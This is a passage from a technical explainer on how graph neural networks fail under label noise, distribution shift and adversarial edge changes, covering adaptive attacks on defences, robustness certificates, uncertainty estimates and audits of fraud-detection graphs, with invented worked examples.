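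Ignoring degree when selecting targets inflates success rates, because nodes with many links are much harder to attack successfully. On Cora, Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD misled four undefended GNNs on an average of 88% of targets with one link, 61% with five and 31% with ten. The decline is somewhat uneven, and the figures for higher degrees vary widely. Including degree in the selection lowered success rates by 9.8% on average and by about 15% on the citation graph PubMed.

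Part of this difference comes from how testers define the budget. If v had 99 neighbours and the same score of 0.35, its values would add up to 35 instead of 1.4. An attacker would need to link v to 18 accounts with a feature of −2.0 to make the sum negative, instead of one. With a fixed budget of five edges, the attack would fail.

Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to a node's degree instead. They found that the number of changes needed to mislead a model about a node usually grows in proportion to its degree too, which agrees with the earlier finding. A fixed budget is more realistic when every fake payment costs money or risks discovery, while a proportional budget is more realistic when investigators look for changes that are unusual for the account.

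### Attacks adapted to the defence

The benchmark's low rates for GNNGuard come from attackers who did not know it was in use. An *adaptive* attack takes the defence into account. The filter from the toy model shows why this matters.

Suppose the attacker may make two edge changes at v. Against the undefended model, the most damaging pair is to add d and remove a, which gives v a score of (0.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 2.0)/4 = −0.40. If a tester tries the same two changes on the filtered model, the filter discards d, the score is 0.4/3 = 0.13, and v stays in class 1, so the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the filter removes a and b instead, because the filter cannot restore missing edges. Only c is left, the score is (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.20, and v changes class.

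Mujkanovic and colleagues showed how often real defences have this weakness. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven well-known ones, including Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GRAND and GNNGuard. They then tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy and designed an attack against it using full knowledge of the model. They tested targeted and global attacks, made before and after training, on two small citation graphs.

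Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under the custom attacks than under attacks planned on an ordinary GCN. Almost half the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and a defence that aggregates with a softened median were still more robust than the undefended GCN in some settings, but by less than their designers had reported. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, as it is against the filter in the toy model.

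The figure of 40% does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. For global attacks, the researchers plot accuracy against the budget and measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\,db$$

Here c(b) is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget b, a is the accuracy of the model without edges, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Above that budget, the defender would do better to ignore the graph. Unlike the success rates in the benchmark, the measure also penalises a defence that gains robustness by lowering accuracy on clean data.

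In an invented example, a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 60%, the accuracy of a model without edges, as an attack changes more edges. A weak attack needs to change 10% of the edges to reach 60%, while an adaptive one needs 6%. The area between the accuracy curve and the 60% line is then 100 under the weak attack and 60 under the adaptive one, a drop of 40%. With 5% of the edges changed, accuracy is 70% under the weak attack and about 63% under the adaptive one.

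An adaptive test can still be too weak. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, but it did far less damage than a later one by Mujkanovic and colleagues. The later attack brought SVD-GCN's accuracy on the citation graph Cora-ML below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. A first working version took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN. A defence may therefore look strong only because nobody has spent enough time designing an attack against it.

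The researchers published the altered graphs from their attacks so that designers can run an easier preliminary check on a new defence. If any of these graphs defeats the defence, it is not robust. Passing proves little, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack built for a defence did more damage than any attack built for another. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the check if the graphs made to attack it had been left out.

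The 2023 revision of *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* accepts this result and calls for tests with more sophisticated attacks. Ngo and colleagues repeat the warning but excluded attacks designed to bypass each defence's core mechanism from their benchmark, arguing that attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods in practice. They did run PR-BCD directly on defended models as well as on a surrogate, and report only marginal differences.

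This is consistent with the earlier study, because running a standard search on a defended model is a limited form of adaptation. When a defence removes an edge entirely, small trial changes to that edge do not affect the output, so they give the search no information about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around such obstacles separately for each defence.

The 6.3% to 8.4% for GNNGuard is therefore a reasonable estimate of the risk from an attacker who uses existing tools without knowing the defence. It underestimates the worst case, as the damage from deletions in the earlier tests showed. It is less certain how far the earlier result applies to newer defences. RUNG, one of the strongest in the 2026 benchmark, was not among the seven, so a custom attack might or might not defeat it.

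### Certificates and the gap they leave

An attack can fail even though a better one would succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no permitted change can alter a prediction. For the toy model with a median, checking all seven single-edge changes at v is enough for a certificate, since v stays in class 1 every time. Larger graphs and budgets allow too many combinations to check, so a certificate has to rely on a bound.

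Here is a simple one for the toy model with a mean. Suppose the bank knows only that every feature lies between −2 and 2. Adding or removing one edge can then lower the sum of the values at a node by at most 2. If the sum is S, the prediction of class 1 is safe from any k edge changes as long as

$$S > 2k$$

The version of v with 99 neighbours has a sum of 35, which proves it safe from 17 changes. The original v has a sum of 1.4, which is too small to prove it safe from even one change.

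Certificates are conservative, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack would work. If d were absent from the eight-node graph, no single edge change could flip v, but the certificate would still fail because it allows for an account with a feature of −2, which the graph would not contain.

Certificates and attacks together bracket a model's true robustness:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under the best attack found}$$

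Suppose a model is tested on 100 nodes against an attacker with a budget of five edge changes per node. A certificate proves that 40 nodes stay correctly classified under any such attack, and the best attack found leaves 68 correctly classified. The model's accuracy under the worst possible attack within this budget is therefore between 40% and 68%, and the status of 28 nodes is unknown. Without any change to the model, an adaptive attack that breaks ten more nodes would lower the upper bound to 58%, and a better proof that covers five more would raise the lower bound to 45%.

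The bracket is valid only if both numbers refer to the same model, nodes, stage and permitted changes. For example, a proof that covers only edge deletions cannot be paired with an attack that adds edges. Testers must also count only correct predictions toward certified accuracy, because a certificate can also prove that a wrong prediction will not change.

For global attacks, certifying each node separately understates the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose one false edge could flip the correct prediction for node p and a different one could flip the correct prediction for node q, but no single edge could flip both. Neither node has a certificate for one change, so the certified accuracy for the pair is 0%. But an attacker limited to one change can flip only one of the predictions, so accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 50%. The survey describes a *collective* certificate by Schuchardt and colleagues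 (2021) that accounts for this by considering many predictions under one shared attack.

Certificates remain uncommon in practice. Ngo and colleagues left them out of the benchmark because most of the defences they tested do not provide one, so the results give only an upper bound on each model's robustness.

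## Finding out which threat made a model fail

Testers know which threat a model faces because they create it. When a model fails in use, its owners see only wrong predictions and have to infer the cause. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* relates the three threats to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned.

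In the survey's "unified view", inherent noise is the main source of aleatoric uncertainty because it is "irreducible even given access to infinite samples". Distribution shift and adversarial attacks cause epistemic uncertainty, which a team can reduce by training on examples from other domains or examples of attacks. If this were right, a team could diagnose a failure by collecting more data. Errors that disappeared would point to a shift or an attack, and those that remained to noise.

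### What more data can and cannot remove

Label noise is the easiest part of this view to check. Suppose there are two classes and annotators flip each label with probability ρ. If an account with a given ego-graph is fraudulent with probability p, the probability that its recorded label is "fraudulent" is

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,p$$

For any ρ below 50%, this is above 50% exactly when p is. The noise brings the two probabilities closer together but does not change which class is more probable, so a model with enough data can still learn the right answer.

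Suppose a group of accounts have identical ego-graphs and are all fraudulent, and the model predicts the majority of their recorded labels. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the model is wrong 20% of the time with one label, 5.8% with five and 0.4% with 15. If 40% are flipped, it is still wrong 21% of the time with 15 labels, but only about 2% with 101.

When annotators flip 20% of labels, no model can predict the next *recorded* label correctly more than 80% of the time, however much data it has. The noise is therefore irreducible when the target is the recorded label, but not when it is the true class. Patterned noise can be worse. If most labels in a class are changed to the same wrong label, as under pairwise noise at a rate of 57.5%, more data makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

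Distribution shift is considered reducible, but more data from the old source does not help a model learn a new concept. In the earlier currency exchange example, honest customers replaced the fraudsters. Another million records from before the change would only strengthen the association the model has learned between links to the exchange and fraud, while records from after the change would correct it.

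Ordinary sampling does not remove the worst case either. More clean accounts might help a model place its cut-off more precisely, but they do not change the features or edges around v in the eight-node graph, and a false link to d still lowers v's score from 0.35 to −0.12. Randomly altered graphs are also unlikely to include the damaging change. In a graph of 3,000 nodes, a node has 2,999 possible single-edge changes. If only one of them is harmful, 100 copies with one random change each have about a 3% chance of including it. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes, and its benefit comes from that search rather than from the amount of data.

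The survey specifies the right kind of data for shift and attack, and in one place mentions sampling "with expertise". But by that standard noise is also reducible, because a second annotator can correct a wrong label.

### Criticism of the two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the trouble lies in the division itself. A common way to separate the two kinds uses a set of possible models, each with a probability that reflects how well it fits the data:

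$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

H is entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and log 2 for a fair coin flip. The aleatoric term is the entropy of each possible model θ's prediction, averaged over the models. The epistemic term, called mutual information, measures how much the models' predictions differ.

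Suppose a bank automatically blocks every account linked to a new exchange and never investigates any of them. Two models fit its records equally well, one predicting that all these accounts are fraudulent and the other that all are honest. Each model is certain, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole uncertainty of log 2 is epistemic. Investigating a single account would remove this uncertainty, but the data the bank collects in its normal business will never reduce it, because they include no labels for these accounts.

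The paper proves that no classification can satisfy both of the usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty, which equate it with the mutual information and with the part that vanishes with more training data. It concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how new data is acquired. This fits the three threats well. For example, if a clerk mistyped the feature of account a, records of other accounts will not correct it, but calling the account holder will. A useful diagnosis therefore includes both the kind of uncertainty and the observation that would resolve it.

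The division also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can find structure in what looked like noise. For example, standard GNNs cannot count triangles. If fraudsters form triangles and honest customers do not, a fraudster and an honest customer can look identical to such a GNN. Their labels then seem random, but a model given triangle counts could predict them.

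Researchers disagree about what to call such errors. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, some call an error aleatoric if no model of the chosen type can avoid it, while others call it reducible because a better type of model could. The choice also affects what counts as epistemic uncertainty, which many methods define as the total minus the aleatoric part.

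Graph data add their own ambiguity, because an edge missing from the records can be classed as a source of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley and Tolloso, 2026) lists missing edges as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge about a graph's topology as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

### Whether a model's uncertainty reveals the cause

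The survey also proposes using uncertainty estimates to detect outliers, unfamiliar samples and adversarial samples. This could work even if the theory behind it is flawed, as long as each threat changes the estimates.

Bazhenov and colleagues tested the simplest estimate, the entropy of a GNN's predicted class probabilities, on their three structural splits. They measured detection by the chance that a random shifted node gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The averages over eight graphs, with half the nodes on the training side, were:

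| Split | Accuracy lost on shifted nodes | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 81.4% |
| Locality | 13.6% | 85.7% |
| Density | 5.5% | 52.1% |

The density shift reduced accuracy more than the popularity shift did, but the model's uncertainty hardly reflected it. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to GNNs' inability to count triangles, which determine the density around a node.

Detection varied around this average in a partly reassuring way. On CoraML, where the density shift reduced accuracy by 17.1%, detection reached 81.6%. On OGB-Products, detection was only 36.0%, but the shift reduced accuracy by just 0.1%, so there was little to warn about. Poor detection is dangerous on a graph such as AmazonComputer, where accuracy fell by 7.9% and detection was 44.2%, because the model was, if anything, less uncertain about the shifted nodes than about familiar ones.

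Making a model more robust to distribution shift can also make shifted nodes harder to detect from its uncertainty. Bazhenov and colleagues changed the GNN's architecture so that each node's own features counted more independently of its neighbours'. On the popularity split, accuracy on shifted nodes improved on five of seven graphs and stayed about the same on the other two, but detection of those nodes got worse on all seven. A drop in uncertainty after a model update is therefore not evidence that the data have returned to normal.

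Some of the missing warnings come from how models compute probabilities. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of −3 and −5, although the second node provides far less evidence for either class. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, use an energy score that keeps this information:

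$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

where $z_c$ is the raw score for class c. The energy is −2.1 for the first node and 2.9 for the second, so a threshold on energy could flag the second node when a threshold on entropy could not.

One number is unlikely to serve every purpose. Xu and colleagues still use the averaged probabilities for calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They recommend using one version of their model by itself for calibration and another, combined with an ordinary GNN, for detection and for accuracy under shift. They report strong results on all three tasks, but they ran the tests themselves.

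Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar nodes would not identify the cause, because a new kind of customer, a garbled import and an attacker's fake account can all look unfamiliar. An attack can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer, so although high uncertainty is a good reason to examine a node, low uncertainty does not rule out an attack. With a false link to d, the score of v is −0.12, which is wrong but close to the cut-off. With false links to both d and e, the score is −0.27, which is still wrong and further from the cut-off.

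### One benchmark for several threats

Some researchers test the same models against several threats, which could show whether each threat causes a characteristic pattern of failure. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents GRL-Safety, a benchmark with twelve methods and 25 datasets. The methods range from DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use only edges, to GNNs and to graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs before being adapted to a new one. The benchmark covers corrupted inputs, distribution shift, class imbalance, fairness and the quality of explanations, but not adaptive attacks.

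Unlike most tests of inherent noise, the corruption tests measure how a model trained on clean data performs on noisy data, rather than how well a model learns from noisy data. Guo and colleagues train each model on the clean graph, freeze it, and corrupt the graph only at prediction time. They either add random errors to the features or delete edges, but do not add false edges or change labels. Formally, this corruption is also a distribution shift, because the test graph is noisier than the training graph.

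At the strongest setting, the errors in each feature have twice the standard deviation of the feature itself, or half of all edges are missing. The average losses on four graphs, in percentage points of accuracy, include:

| Method | Feature errors | Missing edges |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| OFA | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepWalk | does not use features | 9.6 |

UniGraph2 was about as robust as GAT to missing edges but much less robust to feature errors. LLaGA, which feeds a node's neighbourhood to a language model, was less robust to missing edges than to feature errors. A model's stability under one kind of corruption is therefore a poor guide to its stability under another.

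GAT's loss of 1.3 points looks surprisingly small for errors twice as large as the features' normal variation. The loss is probably small because each node has 768 features with independent errors, which partly cancel when added. Suppose each feature separates two classes by 0.2 standard deviations. Summed over 768 features, the separation is 154, while the typical error is only 2 × √768, or 55. Averaging over neighbours cancels more of the error, but errors in a shared direction would not cancel this way.

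Guo and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the kind of shift. GraphMAE lost the least accuracy, 6.8 points on average, when the test nodes had few links. OFA lost the least, 9.6 points, when models trained on papers from up to 2010 classified papers from 2017 onwards. The best method could also differ within one kind of shift. On two knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, the models had to rank entities withheld from their training on the task. OFA came first of ten methods on one graph and last on the other.

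However, ranking models by how much their scores drop can mislead. On unfamiliar scaffolds in the molecule dataset BACE, GraphSAGE's score dropped the least, from 66.7 to 56.9, on a scale where guessing scores 50. OFA's score dropped almost twice as much, from 84.0 to 66.6, but was still higher than GraphSAGE's. Teams should choose a model by its score under shift, but they need the size of the drop to explain a failure.

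In the fairness results, GFT after ordinary training was 14.6 points more accurate on the best-connected fifth of WikiCS's test nodes than on the worst-connected fifth, so nodes with few links are harder for it. When a test trains on well-connected nodes and measures the drop in accuracy on poorly connected ones, part of the drop comes from this difficulty and would remain without any shift.

The class imbalance test produces a clearer pattern of errors. Guo and colleagues remove training examples from the rarer classes but leave the test set alone, which creates a label shift. On Cora, as the size ratio of the largest class to each rare class rose from 5 to 10 to 20, a GCN's recall on the rare classes fell from 58% to 41% to 25%, while its recall on the common classes rose from 86% to 90%. If a model in use misses more of one class and fewer of another, a mismatch in class frequencies is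 a reasonable first cause to check.

### Mild noise against an extreme shift

*From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, by Shuai Yan and colleagues, reports mild losses under moderate label noise on artificial graphs and errors 48 to 316 times as large under a severe shift. They conclude that companies should give monitoring for shift a substantially higher priority than cleaning labels. Knowing how they built the data helps in judging that advice.

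The training graph has 500 nodes and the shifted test graph has 200. Each node has six features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and edges connect nodes with similar features. The target for node i is

$$y_i = x_i^{\top} w + \epsilon_i$$

where the six weights in w lie between 1 and 2 and $\epsilon_i$ is small. The label noise is random with a mean of zero, and the shift moves the test features by about five standard deviations and changes their spread.

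Errors in the targets do less harm when their mean is zero. The average recorded target for a given set of features is still the true one, so the errors tend to cancel as the model fits many nodes. If 30% of the targets had errors 1.5 times as large as the targets' standard deviation, an ordinary linear regression on 500 nodes would have an extra squared error of only about 0.11. The GCN's mean squared error rose by 0.16, from 3.49 to 3.65. If the same share of targets were all too high by one standard deviation, the regression's predictions would be about 1.1 too high on average, which would add 1.2 to the squared error however many nodes the graph had.

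The shift, by contrast, makes the targets themselves much larger. Take every weight to be 1.5, the middle of the range. The targets then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 6 × 1.5² = 13.5. If all six features rise by five standard deviations, the mean target rises to 6 × 1.5 × 5 = 45. Now consider a "model" that ignores its input and always predicts 0. Leaving the change in spread aside, its mean squared error is

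$$13.5 \;\text{ before the shift}, \qquad 45^2 + 13.5 \approx 2{,}039 \;\text{ after it}$$

This is a 151-fold increase for a model that has learned nothing, which is within the GNNs' range of 48- to 316-fold. The small GCN's error of 691 under shift is about a third of 2,039, so under these assumptions its predictions rose with the targets, but by less.

The correlation between predictions and targets is fairer evidence of damage, since adding a constant to the targets or multiplying them by a positive number does not change it. For the small GCN, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.18, so the shift did harm the model. But the factors of 48 to 316 exaggerate how much worse the shift was than the noise.

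The claim of a "phase transition" under noise also needs care. The abstract describes a sharp decline in performance that begins only at about 50% noise. But at the strongest noise level, the error was 3.65 with 30% of targets corrupted, 4.69 with 40%, 5.02 with 50% and 5.23 with 60%. The largest of these increases was from 30% to 40%, and the main text describes the change as gradual.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no intermediate shifts. A company could guide its spending by plotting the error at many levels of each fault, then marking on both curves the levels it finds in its own data. A company with 30% wrong labels and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation might well do better to clean its labels first.

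### Auditing the records

A team can't learn from either study what happened to its own model. The team needs to examine the failures, starting with a saved copy of the graph, the model's weights and its predictions, because correcting records before saving them can destroy the evidence.

The first step is to check whether the failures are real, because when the model's answer disagrees with a test label, the label may be wrong. A second annotator should label a sample of these disagreements without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction.

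The same annotator should also relabel a random sample of the training data. If 12 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimated noise rate is 6%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 10%. Failures alone cannot give this rate, because labels near them may be worse than labels elsewhere.

An audit can prevent a costly mistake. In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 20% of each class, so the training data showed 26% fraud although the true rate was 10%. A team that saw 26% in training and 10% in correctly labelled recent data could mistake this for label shift. It would then multiply the model's odds of fraud by

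$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.26/0.74} = 0.32$$

For an account with a true fraud probability of 50%, the model has learned a probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, which is correct. The unnecessary correction would lower it to 24%. Relabelling old accounts exposes the error, because the old labels would be correct if label shift were the only problem.

False edges and missing edges need separate audits. To find false edges, the team can sample recorded edges and check each against its source, such as a bank statement. Missing edges do not appear in such a sample, and checking random unlinked pairs is impractical. If 800 edges are missing among 4.5 million pairs, only about one pair in 5,600 is a missing edge. The team can find missing edges more efficiently by picking some accounts, collecting their complete statements and comparing every payment with the graph.

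An error found near a failure may not have caused it, so the team should correct the error and run the model again. If removing the false link between v and d returns v to class 1, the link was necessary for the failure. If the error is in the training data, the team has to retrain the model after correcting it. The team should also retrain several times without the correction, because a new random start changes some predictions by itself.

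### Separating a shift from harder data

To look for a shift, the team can compare a random split of the old data with a split that resembles actual use, such as training on last year's accounts and testing on this year's. A lower score on the second split is not enough, since this year's accounts may be harder to classify or have worse labels. A third test, which trains on new data, separates these explanations. In an invented case with the same number of training labels each time, the results might be:

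| Training accounts | Test accounts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's, withheld from training | 90% |
| Last year's | This year's | 78% |
| This year's | The same as in the row above, withheld from training | 87% |

The model loses 12 points on the new accounts. Training on new data recovers 9 of them, so the shift between years explains most of the loss. The other 3 points remain even when the training and test data match, which suggests that the new accounts are harder or noisier. This test would also separate GFT's difficulty with poorly connected nodes from the effect of a shift in degree.

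The team then has to find out what changed. Checking recall within each class helps, as it did with the Elliptic data, where recall fell before the fraud rate did. The third test cannot rule out an attack, because fraudsters who adopted a new disguise this year would produce the same table.

### Comparing the failures with chance

If an audit finds altered edges, the team can test whether they did more harm than random changes would. Both kinds of change have the same form, written $A + \Delta_A$ in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, so the team can keep the size of $\Delta_A$ fixed, choose its entries at random many times, and count how often the model fails. The random changes should match the observed ones in the number of additions and deletions at each node, because a model is easier to mislead about nodes with few links.

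Suppose an audit finds 50 altered nodes, each with one wrong edge, and the model misclassifies 20 of them. It classified all 50 correctly without the changes. Each node resembles v in the eight-node graph, where one of seven possible changes is harmful. If every change is equally likely and the nodes are independent, the expected number of failures and its standard deviation are

$$50 \times \tfrac{1}{7} = 7.1, \qquad \sqrt{50 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times \tfrac{6}{7}} = 2.5$$

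Twenty failures are more than five standard deviations above the average. The chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 130,000, so the team can safely reject uniform random error. It cannot conclude that someone attacked the model, because several other explanations predict the same number:

- **Accidents with a pattern.** A clerk may confuse account numbers that resemble those of a few notorious accounts. If this makes the harmful change happen 40% of the time, the expected number of failures is 20.
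- **A mixture.** An attacker may have altered 15 of the nodes and succeeded each time, while accidents altered the other 35 and caused 35/7 = 5 failures.
- **Shared causes.** The changes may have come in five batches of ten, with every change in a batch either harmful or harmless. Twenty failures then mean two bad batches. If each batch has a 1 in 7 chance of being bad, two or more bad ones occur 15% of the time.
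- **Selection.** If the team found some of the nodes because customers complained about wrong decisions, failures are overrepresented from the start.

The result is also evidence against an attacker who knew the model and chose all 50 changes to cause errors, since that attacker should have succeeded nearly every time. An attacker who knew less, or who wanted to avoid detection, could still have caused 20 failures.

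Seven failures among the 50 nodes, the number expected by chance, would not rule out an attack either, because the attacker might have cared about only one of those nodes. To investigate a suspected attack on a single account, the team has to examine that account and check who gained from the wrong decision.

If the changes were in the training data, each random comparison requires retraining the model. A team may be able to retrain only a hundred models, which is too few to establish a probability as small as 1 in 130,000. A hundred models could still show that 20 failures is far outside the usual range.

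### Examining where the changes came from

Records of where the changes came from can sometimes distinguish between the explanations when the statistics cannot. If the log shows that all 50 edges came from one import program that joined customers with similar names, the batch explanation becomes much more likely. If 15 of the 20 harmful edges came from one login that made no harmless changes, an attack becomes more likely, because an ordinary clerk's mistakes should include many harmless ones.

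Timing can help too. A sudden rise in errors just after a software update suggests a fault in the update, while a series of small test payments followed by a successful one suggests that someone was probing the model. For wrong labels, the team can compare annotators. A uniformly high error rate suggests poor training, but an annotator whose labels are wrong only for one shop's customers deserves a closer look.

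None of these patterns is conclusive. The login with 15 harmful edits might belong to a clerk who handles only difficult accounts, or an intruder may have stolen it. Border cases of intent, such as false profiles, still need the judgement described earlier. The table sets out what each check can support:

| Finding | Explanation it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling finds many wrong training labels, and correcting them restores accuracy | Label noise | Someone flipped the labels deliberately |
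| Accuracy drops on new data and recovers after training on new data | Distribution shift | New disguises, or a new recording error |
| Altered edges cause far more failures than random ones | Changes that are not uniformly random | An attack, accidents with a pattern, or a shared cause |
| The harmful changes have one source with few harmless changes | An attack | A specialised clerk or a faulty program |

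### Threats that occur together

*Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* notes that the three threats may occur together and calls for a unified solution. GRL-Safety and the study by Yan and colleagues each apply one fault at a time, so they cannot show how faults combine. DrugOOD, which the survey describes as a benchmark for distribution shift with noisy data, is a partial exception.

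Testing faults separately can miss a failure that they cause together. In the eight-node graph, suppose a clerk accidentally adds the link between v and e, and an intruder later deletes the genuine link between v and a. The score of v in each situation is:

| | Link to a intact | Link to a deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **No false link to e** | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| **False link to e** | 0.08 | −0.15 |

The model still places v in class 1 when only one fault is present, but places it in class 0 when both are. Removing either fault corrects the prediction, so a team that removed only the false link might conclude that noise caused the failure and overlook the intruder. The team should test every combination of the suspected faults and compare the scores as well as the predicted classes, because the scores show that each fault alone greatly reduces the margin even though the class stays the same.

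The accidental false link to e also makes v easier to attack. Without the link, only one of the seven possible single-edge changes flips v, but with it three do: adding d, removing a and removing b. A further accidental change would cause an error 43% of the time instead of 14%, and an attacker would need less knowledge of the model. Cleaning up accidental errors can therefore reduce the damage from attacks, even without a specific defence against them.

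A shift can similarly weaken a defence. Suppose a bank defends its model by pruning links between accounts with very different features. If the bank then takes on shops, which differ from private customers in most features, the rule may delete genuine links between the two groups. The bank might blame the new customers for the poor predictions about shops, although the defence had removed information the model needed. Running the model without the defence would show how much of the loss the defence caused.

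A test of all three threats has to combine them in the right order. The tester takes data from the expected conditions of use, adds random errors, and then lets the attacker choose changes to the resulting graph. In symbols, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(G,Y) \sim P_{\text{test}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G + \epsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat{G}), Y\big)\Big]$$

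where G + ε is the graph with its accidental errors and Φ is the set of changes the attacker may make to it. The maximum is inside the average over ε because a real attacker can see the graph with its errors and exploit them. A tester who plans the attack on the clean graph and adds the noise afterwards will tend to underestimate the damage. For v, the attacker who sees the false link to e has three ways to succeed, and two of them involve deleting links that looked safe to lose on the clean graph.

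Testing every combination of three noise levels, two time periods and three attack budgets takes 18 tests, or 180 runs with ten random starts each. The tester also has to search for a new attack whenever the noise, the data or the model changes. A team with limited computing time could begin with the noise level from its own audit, its most recent data and the smallest attack budget it considers realistic.
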